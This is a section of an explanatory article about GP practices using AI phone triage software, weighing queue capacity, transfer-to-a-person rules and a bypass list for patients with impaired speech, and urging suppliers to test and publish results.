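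### An unanswered phone

Practices have a serious objection to strict safeguards. They must keep their phones and online forms open all day, many can't recruit or afford more receptionists, and waiting for perfect software may leave calls unanswered. Callers hung up while queuing 2.8 million times in August 2026, and some of them will have been disabled. NHS England says a pilot of its triage tool in Sussex cut the number of patients waiting on the phone by 29%. But Pulse reports that NHS England hasn't published how many patients used the tool, or whether they just moved from the phone to online requests.

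Generous transfer rules can also bring the queue back. Suppose 200 people ring between eight and ten on a Monday and the receptionists can take 80 calls. If 50 callers ask the software for a person, staff can speak to all of them. If 120 ask, the last 40 get nobody, and a woman recovering from a stroke may be behind people who just dislike talking to a machine. Answering callers on the bypass list first, then those the software has failed to understand, would protect her without refusing anyone else a transfer. The others could leave a message with the software or ask for a callback.

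In an afternoon, a practice can change the number of requests before a transfer, add trigger words and tell patients about the bypass list, so a shortage of receptionists is no reason to delay these changes. Testing the software on 50 people with impaired speech is beyond most practices, but a supplier that sells to hundreds of them could do it once and publish the results for each group. Practices could then refuse to buy from suppliers that haven't done so.
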